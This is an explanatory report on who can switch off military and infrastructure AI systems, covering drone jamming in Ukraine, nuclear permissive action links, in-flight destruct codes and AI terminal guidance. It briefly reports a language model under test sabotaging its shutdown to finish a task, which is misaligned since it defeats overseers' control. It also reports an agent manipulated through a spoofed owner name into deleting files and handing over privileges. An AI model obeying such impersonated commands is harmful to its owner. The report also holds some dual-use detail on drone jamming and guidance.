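# Military and Critical-Infrastructure AI That Cannot Be Switched Off: Demands, Dangers and Override Authority

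## What switching off means and who can do it

An AI system that cannot be switched off keeps working even when someone with a claim to stop it wants it stopped. Armed forces and the operators of power grids and other infrastructure have practical reasons to want such systems. An enemy may jam the radio link, contact may fail for other reasons, or the software's supplier may object to how its customer uses it. A system that keeps running in all these cases is more dependable. But it also leaves someone, such as a drone pilot, a general, a company or a government agency, without the power to intervene, and much of the dispute over these systems is about who that should be.

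A Ukrainian crew lost the ability to recall a Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that carries its own warhead and can circle before it dives. After they launched it at an important target, Ukrainian jamming, a strong radio signal that drowns out the one a receiver is meant to pick up, cut their control. The drone returned to its fallback point and circled there, close to Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system marked it as hostile, and a Ukrainian air-defence crew mistook it for a Russian V2U and destroyed it with interceptor drones. This account comes from a single electronic-warfare specialist, Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, and appears in Новини Донбасу's Ukrainian-language report *«Вогонь по своїх»* ("Fire on one's own").

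The crew could no longer stop the drone, but it still stopped twice, first when it broke off its attack and again when friendly soldiers shot it down. Both were false stops, meaning stops that no rightful authority wanted. If the crew had ordered the drone to return and the jamming had blocked the order, that would have been a missed stop, meaning a stop that a rightful authority wanted but that did not take effect. Designs that guard against one of these errors often make the other more likely.

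### The parties

The operator, the person or unit running the system in the field, is closest to the controls. Commanders and political leaders can order a stop, but the order usually has to go through the operator's equipment. The supplier, the company that built or provides the system, can sometimes act without touching the weapon. SpaceX did this on 1 February 2026, when it blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The block soon began degrading Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, though the institute did not expect it to end strikes nearer the front.

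A regulator can stop a system by giving orders to its supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines.

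An enemy can also jam a system, break into it or destroy it, and might redirect it by imitating the owner's signals. Lithuania's foreign minister accuses Russia of "deliberately" sending Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). But Jaak Tarien, a former commander of Estonia's air force, says in ERR News' *Former Air Force chief* that he tends to think Russia disrupts the drones and they then wander on their own, though he cannot confirm it.

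People outside all of these groups stop systems too. Ukrainian soldiers sometimes disable their own side's drones because they cannot tell them from the enemy's. They jam every radio-controlled drone in range, or cut the optical fibre that connects other drones to their pilots. One soldier said that everyone in his unit carries scissors to cut the fibre, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"*, which relays reporting by Business Insider.

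Being able to stop a system is different from having the authority to stop it. For any stop, Perez asks what the technology allows, who has the authority, what evidence justifies acting, and whose knowledge counts. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm from a public database, and found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where somebody could in principle have stopped it, they mostly lacked legal authority in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous software. The incidents come largely from civilian life, so the 80 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often military stops fail, but the distinction between missing authority and missing means still applies to military systems.

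A stop control and permission to use it may not be enough to get a machine switched off. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes. None of them pressed the marked stop button, although any of them was free to, and the man died ten days later.

### The layers

A stop can act on the weapon or machine, the link to it, the running model, or the stored model. What remains after the stop depends on which of these it acts on.

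Cutting a machine's power, braking it or shooting it down stops it regardless of what its software is doing. Cutting the link, by jamming it, severing a cable or closing a satellite account, only ends communication. The machine then does whatever its designers programmed it to do when it loses contact. The Switchblade, for example, kept flying.

Somebody can shut down the running model, the AI software that takes in data and produces outputs, or leave it running and remove its access to other systems. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only when the ordinary program around it carries it out. If a model is asked to send an email, it outputs a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the email. Revoking that program's password or closing the account therefore prevents the email from being sent, whatever the model outputs. Perez distinguishes hard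 stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. A third kind acts on the computer chips.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer loads to run the model. They are stored in a file that people can copy. Shutting down every running copy of a model leaves the weights ready to load again, and only deleting every copy of the weights would end the model for good. Anthropic's June withdrawal left the weights in place. The company trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the government's order, and by 1 July it had restored access.

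In everyday use, "switching off" also covers several different acts. A stop is any act that ends or suspends what a system is doing. A recall is a stop that makes a weapon return or abandon its attack, so it requires a working link and a weapon that can still carry out the command. Cutting a drone's engine in flight is a stop but not a recall. An override replaces the system's decision with a human one while the system keeps running, as when an officer removes a target from a list proposed by software and the software continues to propose others. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) treat the ability to reject or override an output without breaking the workflow as a condition of real human authority.

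Refusal originates with the supplier, which either trained the model to decline the task or forbids the use in its terms. Strictly speaking, this isn't switching off, because the task never started, but the difference may not matter much to an officer waiting for an answer.

### When something breaks

Engineers decide in advance what a system does when a part fails or a signal disappears. Their choice depends largely on whether the system has a safe state, meaning a condition it can be left in without causing harm. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state", which assumes that such a state exists.

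A fail-safe system goes to its safe state when something breaks. The standard example is a train brake that engages when its air line breaks. A fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps at reduced capacity. Designers build an airliner's flight controls this way because an aircraft in mid-air has no safe state until it lands. A fail-deadly system attacks when its operators lose contact with it or control of it, such as a missile force with standing orders to launch if it stops hearing from its capital.

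The labels describe what designers intended, but circumstances can prevent the intended result. For example, it is sensible for a drone that loses its link to fly to a fallback point and circle, unless people below mistake it for an enemy and have interceptors to shoot it down.

A similar choice arises in software that supports commanders. If a model becomes unavailable, the surrounding system can fail closed, blocking whatever depended on the model, or fail open, letting it through unchecked. Wei and Shu acknowledge that failing closed may be safer, but call it "strategically brittle" when no replacement model is ready.

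### Five meanings of "cannot be switched off"

Some weapons cannot be switched off or recalled once fired. An artillery shell is one, and some new drones come close. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that jamming does not affect an AI-guided version of Russia's Molniya attack drone. Ukrainian crews brought it down by hitting it with interceptors. If such a drone receives no radio signals after launch, a jammer has no signal to block, and the drone's own crew cannot recall it.

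In other cases a stop exists but cannot reach the system. On 19 May 2026 a Ukrainian drone crossed from Russia into south-eastern Estonia amid heavy Russian jamming and false satellite-navigation signals. A Romanian fighter jet serving with NATO shot it down, and Ukraine apologised for the unintended incursion, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). It is unclear whether Ukraine could have ended the flight itself. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said that such drones have built-in kill switches that can destroy them remotely or automatically if they stray, according to RTVI's *Эстония призвала Украину к дисциплине в небе из-за дронов*. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Send Air Defense Experts to Baltic states* mentions a kill switch only as something Ukraine might install. A remote switch needs a working link, and an automatic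 one needs the drone to detect that it is off course. The incursions continued, and by early December Estonia had counted 39 entries on 12 days, with six drones fallen on its territory, as Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports.

In a third sense, an AI that "cannot be switched off" is one that only some parties may stop. An army that runs a company's model on its own network may want its commanders, but not the company, to be able to switch it off. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) was roughly about this. Some restriction of this kind is prudent. Perez describes an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer, that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on instructions from a stranger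 who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The usual defence is to require authenticated commands, which carry cryptographic proof that the sender is entitled to give them.

Even when the stop control works, stopping can do more harm than continuing. In some chemical plants, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the process down in a set order.

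Lastly, the system itself may resist being stopped, as when a language model under test sabotages its shutdown mechanism so that it can finish its task. Engineers call a system corrigible if it does nothing to prevent its correction or shutdown.

People easily confuse these meanings. A commander who wants to prevent the enemy and the supplier from switching off a drone is asking for a stop that only some parties may use, but a drone with no receiver is one that even the commander cannot stop.

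### The case for systems that nobody can interrupt

The argument for building such systems has four premises.

1. An enemy will try to use any stop channel, the path by which a stop command reaches the system. If a signal can send a drone home, the enemy has a reason to block it, copy it or steal it. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, has gone further and warned, as Militarnyi reports, that Russia could take control of Ukrainian drones and aim them at places where people would die.

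2. Forces will lose contact with their systems in combat. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may have to act where communications are denied, and also faster than a commander can intervene. In the second situation even a perfect radio would not help. A weapon that halts whenever it has a lost link, the state of a remote system that no longer receives commands, will halt when its owner most needs it.

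3. Some functions do more harm when they stop. Besides the chemical plant, Perez gives the example of the railway, where halting one train has effects across the network. Defenders of uninterruptible systems would add the air-defence battery that goes quiet during a raid.

4. Those able to stop a system may not answer for its mission. Wei and Shu observe that the state stays legally accountable for military action while a supplier can change the model, tighten its refusals or withdraw it, all in the ordinary course of business and without any ill will. They want the state to keep what they call decision sovereignty, final authority over how an AI-supported decision gets made. Their own remedy is to make suppliers' models replaceable parts inside a structure that the state owns, and they still want the state's own people to be able to interrupt it.

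Anyone who accepts all four premises has a reason to conclude that, for some military and infrastructure functions, a system should keep running no matter who tries to stop it from outside. The strongest version of this conclusion is that nobody should be able to stop the system once it has started. But a person can accept that enemies jam radios and still deny that a company's objections are a reason to remove its ability to switch the system off. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence, and the following sections test them in turn.

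## Off switches an enemy could use

The first premise, that an enemy will try to use any stop channel, is much older than AI weapons. Early in the Cold War, American planners decided not to equip nuclear missiles with a device that would let the United States destroy them after launch, because they feared that the Soviet Union would learn to trigger it. Deployed missiles still don't carry one, and people disagree about whether that is wise.

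### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named this the always/never dilemma. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) explained to a US Senate committee why a government can't give up either requirement. If rivals believe that a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable, they have a reason to strike early in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorised detonation could escalate into catastrophe.

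Measures that help with one demand tend to hurt the other. A president can authorise lower-ranking commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, so that an enemy can't prevent retaliation by destroying the capital. More people are then able to launch by mistake, or without permission. (The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even after its leaders were dead.)

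Feaver also distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent". In both cases the weapon does nothing, and the fault might be the same. But in the second case its owner needed it to work, so the failure amounts to a false stop.

### Coded locks and second keys

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that blocks a weapon's firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy signed a memorandum on such locks for nuclear weapons in NATO, according to an exchange among cryptographers that Karn (1997) quotes in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*. PALs guard against enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, but the original worry was America's own allies, as Bellovin (2004) notes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. So the first PALs were largely a way for the United States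 to keep control of nuclear weapons it had placed within its allies' reach.

A PAL withholds permission. The weapon's normal condition is stopped, and an authenticated command makes it usable. An in-flight destruct device works the other way round, because the weapon is already on its way and an authenticated command stops it. What an enemy can gain by interfering depends on which of these it faces:

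- An enemy that blocks the message carrying a PAL code causes a false stop, since the weapon stays locked. An enemy that forges or steals the code can use a weapon it has captured.
- An enemy that blocks a destruct message causes a missed stop, since the missile flies on. An enemy that forges or steals the destruct code causes a false stop.

Launch orders need authentication too. A duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters and the president answers from a laminated card, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The officer takes a match as proof that the order comes from the president or a lawful successor, but a match is not evidence that the order is sane or that the warning behind it is real.

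Codes do little against an authorised person who misuses them, so the Air Force also divides the power to launch. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes how this works for the Minuteman III, America's land-based nuclear missile. Each launch crew has two members, who must turn a key and three switches at the same moment. This produces one "launch vote", and a launch requires votes from two crews. An aircraft can also send the launch command, which keeps an authorised launch possible if an enemy has compromised every crew on the ground.

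Crews can also inhibit a launch. The designers worried about false stops, so several crews can outvote one that tries to block an authorised launch. The idea goes back at least to James Fletcher's committee, whose findings appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). The committee wanted no single officer to be able to inhibit a launch permanently. It also found a flaw in the existing stop. If an inhibit order followed a launch order, the missile stayed primed, and one more launch order from a different control centre would fire it. Returning the missiles to normal required a visit to each silo. Using the stop therefore left the system closer to an unauthorised launch than it was before, at a time when the crews would be tense and expecting the real order. The committee asked for an automatic reset after a short delay.

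The same committee considered posting officers beside every silo, with a switch that physically cut power to the igniter and the silo door. The Air Force's missile division objected that this would double the cost of operating the missiles over five years. Moving the switches away from the silos would save money, because one officer could control ten missiles, or a commander 150. But the committee observed that each move farther away made the system more vulnerable to sabotage. Stop controls in general have this problem, because a switch that works from farther away gives an intruder more places to interfere with it.

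Some stops avoid this by having no remote channel. American warheads contain sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, acceleration and change of altitude of a real flight, so dropping one should not set it off. Minuteman silos also contain a safing switch. While it is set, the launch crew can monitor the missile but can't launch it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015). An enemy can't operate the switch by radio, but reversing it is slow because two maintenance workers and two guards must travel to the silo. US Strategic Command estimated in 1994 that changing the alert status of all 580 missiles then in service would take about four days, though it appears to take less time.

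All of these controls depend on people following the rules. Feaver describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to find ways round the restrictions. Their superiors may never find out. According to a well-known story, the launch code for American missiles was once eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses PALs with other controls on the use of weapons, so it is poor evidence about PALs, although any lock offers little protection if everyone knows the code.

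US Air Force rules require safeguards in nuclear software that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to an October 2024 letter on the Arms Control Association's website. The American system has no way to stop a weapon after launch.

### Destroying a missile in flight

Test missiles carry explosives that a range safety officer can set off by remote command if a missile strays. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, an officer used a similar system to destroy its boosters. Deployed nuclear missiles carry no self-destruct mechanism, and nobody can call them back or give them a new target after launch (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). The campaign website Don't Bank on the Bomb presents a 2018 Boeing contract for a radio-controlled "flight termination receiver" as a plan to change this. But the contract may well concern test flights, which already use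 such receivers, and writers on the subject still described deployed missiles as unstoppable in 2024.

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the fullest argument for making it possible to destroy nuclear missiles after launch. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) begins with a 1971 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each agreed that if it had an accident with a nuclear weapon, it would immediately make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Neither could do much to keep that promise for a missile in flight. Frankel searched archives and asked former officials about any government study of the problem, and found none.

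Frankel's proposed system would have to detect an unauthorised launch, report it to a control centre, let someone there decide to abort, send a destruct signal and tell other countries what is happening. Satellites that watch for Soviet launches could also watch for American ones. Other satellites would relay the signal, because the curve of the earth would usually block a direct transmission. Frankel calculated that the transmitter would need at most 12 watts in a deliberately hard case, where a satellite in geosynchronous orbit sends 50 different codes, each six times within ten minutes, to a simple antenna on the warhead. He expected the main costs to be the satellites and the changes to the warheads' re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry them back through the atmosphere.

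Destroying the missile while its engines are burning would be easiest, since test missiles already carry the equipment to do it, but the engines may burn out before anyone works out that the launch was unauthorised. Frankel therefore preferred to destroy it in the middle of its flight, high above the earth, when there is more time to decide.

By then the target country would probably have seen the missile on radar, and it would need convincing that the danger had passed. Disarming the warhead would be cheap but invisible from outside. A conventional explosion would be visible, though a dishonest government could fake one and leave the warhead intact. Frankel's most convincing option was to detonate the warhead at very low yield, far out in space, so that satellites could detect the X-rays. Cruise missiles are guided throughout their flight, so they could fly to the ocean instead.

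Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reports a similar proposal from former senator Sam Nunn, who wanted self-destruct devices on the nuclear missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries, and thought they would protect against accidental launches better and more cheaply than missile defence.

### Whether an enemy could steal the command

The objection came from the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles. General Thomas Power, an early commander, warned that if a missile could be recalled or destroyed in flight, "knowledge agents" might "dud" it (make it useless). *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes the remark from Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, *Command and Control*. According to Schlosser, the command feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow up all its missiles in mid-flight.

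Frankel's reply first addresses the risk that an enemy could guess the destruct command. The command would be a random number, and the missile would act only if the number it received matched the one it held. A number written as 32 ones and zeros has about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer could run through them quickly, but the missile could limit the number of attempts it accepted. If the limit were 100, an enemy's chance of hitting the right number would be about one in 43 million. Even an enemy that made 100 attempts on each of 400 missiles, all with different codes, would have only about one chance in 107,000 of destroying any of them. Most of the protection comes from limiting the attempts, and a longer number would reduce the enemy's odds further.

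An enemy might instead intercept a new code when the owner replaces the old one, which the owner has to do from time to time in case a spy has learned it. Frankel proposes encrypting the new code with a one-time pad, a random key that both ends hold in advance and use once. In his six-digit example, the missile picks the new code 011010, and the key is 110110. The missile compares the two digit by digit, writes 1 where they agree and 0 where they differ, and transmits the result, 010011. The control centre compares that with its own copy of the key by the same rule to recover 011010. An eavesdropper who has only 010011 learns nothing about the code, because every six-digit code is still equally possible.

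The remaining danger is that someone steals the codes, which may have been what Power meant by "knowledge agents". Frankel admits that nobody can rule out spies. He would keep some codes at the missile fields, where one spy could reach only a small part of the force. He would split others into pieces held at separate centres, so that no single centre could issue a destruct command. If any three pieces out of five were enough, for example, the system would still work after losing two centres. Frankel quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, on what these measures would have to achieve: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

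To meet that demand, Frankel added a disable code. Once the president had irrevocably decided to attack, a second command would switch off the destruct mechanism, and nobody could switch it back on remotely. A stolen destruct code would then be useless against an authorised attack. This was a concession to the critics, because in a deliberate nuclear war Frankel's missiles would be just as impossible to stop as the existing ones. The disable code would also need protection, because anyone who had it and launched without authority could make the missile unstoppable. Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command, even when the authority to launch had passed further down.

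John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, a technology executive, revived the case in 2024. They argue that secure radio links are far better than when officials made the original choice. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from the United States to Russia, and signals could reach it for nearly all of that time, until hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks them. They would load the codes just before launch, so an enemy who had studied the design would still not know them. But they acknowledge assuming that nobody has tampered with the missile's microelectronics. That is a large assumption, because a flaw built into the receivers at the factory could defeat even the best code and could be present in every missile at once.

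### Where the two sides disagree

Frankel and the Strategic Air Command both expect an enemy to attack the stop channel. The command's refusal also depends on three further claims: that the attack has a serious chance of succeeding, that one success could disable much of the force, and that this would be worse than a mistaken missile nobody can stop. Frankel disputes the first two by pointing to the limit on code guesses, the dispersed codes and the disable code. On the third, he suggests that during the Cold War an unauthorised launch may have been about as likely as an authorised one, although governments spent far less on guarding against it. That is a guess about events that never happened, and the opposite guess would be no easier to refute.

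The command's side disputes Frankel's assumption that his extra equipment would stay secure and reliable for decades. He found retired submarine commanders "extremely uncomfortable" with destruct devices, mainly because they made the weapon more complicated and less reliable. The commanders disliked PALs even more. (When Frankel wrote, the nuclear weapons on American ships and submarines had no PALs, and the navy depended on procedures.) A PAL can stop a commander from firing, whereas a destruct device acts only after he has fired. Their preference suggests they cared about who held the power to stop a weapon, as well as whether an enemy could steal it.

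Another objection is that even a destruct code nobody could steal might make a president readier to order a launch, because a launch that can be taken back feels less final. Frankel saw this ability as an advantage, since a country that launched on warning of an attack would gain about twenty minutes to find out whether the warning was real. He acknowledged that a president might use the device to "play chicken", but he thought the history of the previous forty years made that unlikely.

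### Three holders of a stop key

The figures below, invented for illustration, compare a weapon with an open stop channel, one with a guarded channel and one with none.

Suppose three people hold keys to a weapon's stop command. On any mission, each has a 0.9 chance of being reachable and a 0.01 chance of having their key compromised by an enemy, and these chances are independent. An enemy with enough keys stops the weapon. The weapon needs stopping on one mission in 1,000. A false stop does 10 units of harm and a missed stop does 1,000.

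| Rule | Chance a needed stop gets through | Chance of a false stop | Expected cost per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one holder can stop | 0.999 | 0.0297 | 0.298 |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.972 | 0.000298 | 0.031 |
| All three must agree | 0.729 | 0.000001 | 0.271 |
| Nobody can stop | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

Under the two-holder rule, a needed stop gets through if at least two of the three holders are reachable. The probability is 0.243 for exactly two (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) plus 0.729 for all three (0.9³), or 0.972. By the same method, an enemy has a 0.000298 probability of triggering a false stop. The expected loss is 10 × 0.000298 from false stops plus 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.028 from missed ones, or about 0.031.

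Requiring two of the three holders to agree leads to roughly a ninth of the losses of either other key rule. If any one holder can stop the weapon, the enemy has three chances to find a weak one. If all three must agree, the enemy has almost no chance of stopping it, but more than a quarter of the needed stops fail because someone can't be reached. Having no stop channel leads to the largest losses.

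The ranking depends on the assumed costs. Requiring all three holders would have the lowest cost if a false stop cost more than about 820. The weapon with no stop channel would have the lowest cost only if a false stop cost more than about 729,000, which is over 700 times as much as a missed stop. On these assumptions, even a commander who worries much more about false stops than missed ones should want the channel.

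But nearly all of the guarded channel's advantage depends on the assumption that the three key holders would be compromised independently. Suppose that one tenth of each holder's risk comes from a flaw common to all three, such as a bug in the software that stores their keys. Each holder still has a 0.01 chance of compromise, but now there is a 0.001 chance that the enemy gets all the keys at once. The chance of a false stop under the three-holder rule rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The weapon with no stop channel then has the lowest expected loss once the loss from a false stop exceeds about 780, which is less than the loss from a missed stop.

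The holders may also all depend on the same communication link. If all three rely on one radio relay that works nine times in ten, a needed stop gets through at most nine times in ten under any rule. Under the any-one rule, the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nuclear officials have long known about this problem. The 1961 U.S. Air Force committee warned against assuming that people in similar environments act independently, and noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It thought two people might be too few for a system that could launch 50 missiles at once, since nobody knew how easily a pair might collude. It also recommended a barrier to keep the two launch officers from seeing each other during a launch.

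Ordinary fatigue can have the same effect as collusion. In April and May of one year, Minuteman crews at bases in North Dakota and Montana left their control centre's blast door open while one of the two officers slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. The rules let one officer nap, but only with the door closed. Two crews in different states broke the same rule within about a month, which makes it hard to treat crews as independent safeguards.

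The committee was just as sceptical of very small probabilities. Minuteman's designers had specified tiny chances of accidental launch, and the committee replied that the designers were much more likely to have overlooked the worst way the system could fail. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, raises a similar concern about current official estimates of the reliability of nuclear command systems. The same doubt applies to the 0.000001 in the table, which no one could confirm by testing.

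### A guarded channel or none

The risk that enemies will try to use any stop channel is a good reason not to build an unguarded one. If a weapon obeys a radio signal without checking who sent it, anyone who sends that signal can stop it. If an AI agent recognizes its owner only by display name, anyone who copies the name can stop the agent. Attackers who cut power to a city through the grid operator's own controls exploit much the same weakness.

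An owner can keep a shutdown channel and make it harder for an enemy to use by requiring authenticated commands, limiting the number of attempts and dividing the keys among people who don't share a building, a radio or a software supplier. Leaving the channel out makes sense if the owner can't achieve that separation and a single theft could disable the whole force when the country depends on it. The Strategic Air Command believed it was in that position. Frankel's design at least casts doubt on this, since his dispersed codes would limit what one theft could do and his disable code would protect a deliberate attack. But nobody has built his system, so nobody knows how secure its secrets would be.

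Most drones are an easier case. If each has its own key, an enemy who captures one and extracts the key can stop only the drone it already holds. A false stop then loses one aircraft, while a missed stop may kill the people underneath it, so a guarded channel is much better than none. But if a manufacturer puts the same key in ten thousand drones for convenience, one captured drone could let an enemy ground them all, and the general's objection to missiles with destruct devices becomes reasonable for these drones too.

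The risk that an enemy might use an off switch is no reason to remove one that an enemy can't reach, such as a switch inside a guarded silo. Nor is it a reason to deny a commander or supplier whose keys are well protected the power to stop the weapon. That requires a separate argument about who should have authority over it.

Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming. An enemy that can't forge a stop command may still be able to block a real one, and the weapon then does whatever its designers chose in advance.

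## What weapons do when orders cannot reach them

Drone crews in Ukraine often lose contact with their aircraft. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports the results of six months with a Ukrainian attack team in 2024 and 2025. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small single-use aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. Enemy jamming downed 31 percent of the team's flights. About 3 percent more failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3 percent because of interference from other drones.

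This team lost contact with its systems on more than a third of its flights, which is consistent with the second premise, that forces will lose contact with their systems in combat. It doesn't settle what a weapon should do during a loss of contact, which may last ten seconds or an hour.

### How jamming cuts the links

A pilot controls an FPV drone over two radio links, one carrying commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Pilots can see the jamming on screen, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. When the displayed signal-to-noise ratio drops to about zero decibels, the noise is as strong as the signal and the pilot is losing the drone.

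Defenders can jam a drone more easily as it nears its target, because it is then close to their jammers and far from its pilot. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a drone 10 km from its pilot and 200 m from an equally powerful jammer receives the jamming signal about 2,500 times more strongly than the commands. Russian troops place portable jammers with a range of roughly 200–300 m around valuable equipment, so pilots tend to lose control in the last seconds of a flight, near the most important targets. Larger jammers cover wider areas, and Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a strip of electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the Russian border.

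Jammers also drown out satellite navigation signals, which are very faint by the time they reach the ground. This doesn't affect standard FPV drones, which don't carry a satellite navigation receiver. Some long-range drones navigate without the signals by comparing their camera images with stored satellite images, along a route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints.

Operators can lose contact with a weapon without any enemy action. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and a drone starts to lose its link as it nears the ground. Jajcay describes pilots who fly the drone higher, point it at the target and hope momentum will carry it there after they lose control.

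Crews first tried to keep the link to their drones. In 2023, FPV radios mainly used two bands, at 868 and 915 MHz. They have since spread across a range of about 300 to 1,200 MHz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews. Jammers along the front still don't cover all of it. Both armies also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which no jammer can affect. The pilot keeps full control, including the ability to call off the attack. But the fibre can snag, and it is expensive enough that keeping contact depends partly on what an army will spend. When Jajcay wrote, 10 km of fibre roughly doubled the price of a drone. The price of a 50 km spool has since risen from about $300 to $2,500, according to The Kyiv Independent.

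The cheaper solution is to let the drone fly the last part alone. The pilot finds a target, places a cursor over it and flips a switch. In a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm then follows the target's image from frame to frame while another flies the drone. The module costs $50 to $100. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the drone can keep flying toward the target after it enters that range and loses the link. Another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had extended the range of its Underdog module from 400 m to 2,000 m by the summer of 2025. By the end of that year it had supplied more than 50,000 modules, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

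Russia has moved in the same direction, though early claims about its weapons need caution. Breaking Defense reported that Russia's Lancet attack drone seemed to offer automatic target locking, but that an analysis of operators' videos suggested the Russians had turned the feature off. By June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that Russia and Ukraine were both fitting limited AI functions into new drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI in Ukraine to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that attack supply lines.

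### How much onboard guidance helps

Commentators often repeat that onboard guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A 2026 Fox News opinion piece credits the figure to unnamed "reports", while The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* correctly credits Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS. Bondar got the numbers from interviews. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were right, but the study gives no count of launches and hits to support them. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that guided drones were also still rare, at about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's total.

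The upper figure had circulated earlier as a forecast. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting 30–50 percent of their targets, and new pilots as few as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted around 80 percent with AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Bondar's interviewees may have confirmed that prediction from experience or repeated a number already well known in the industry.

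The lower figure depends on the pilot. Bondar also reports that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. A rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate of those operators, not the three to four times given in the study's summary. The rate also depends on which missions are counted. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43 percent of flights, but the rate drops to 20 to 30 percent if missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference are included.

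Jajcay's figures allow a rough check on the claim. If guidance had rescued every flight the team lost to jamming or interference, and every rescued drone had hit and exploded, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 80 percent. These assumptions are generous, because jammers down some drones before the pilot has found a target to lock on to, and warheads sometimes fail. But guidance would also have corrected some of the pilots' own misses. Overall, 80 percent looks like the top of the plausible range for a team like this one, and even that is less than double its rate without guidance.

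Combat results are sparser and less impressive than the headline. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report on The Fourth Law's module. All ten of the first test launches hit, but a pilot in a brigade that used the module in combat said that only about half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Ten hits in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, but it is still a reason not to rely on tests. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports that developers claimed around 80 percent, while front-line commanders described mixed results. DroneXL (2026) reports that a rate of over 70 percent for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, comes from a sales pamphlet. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human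 control.

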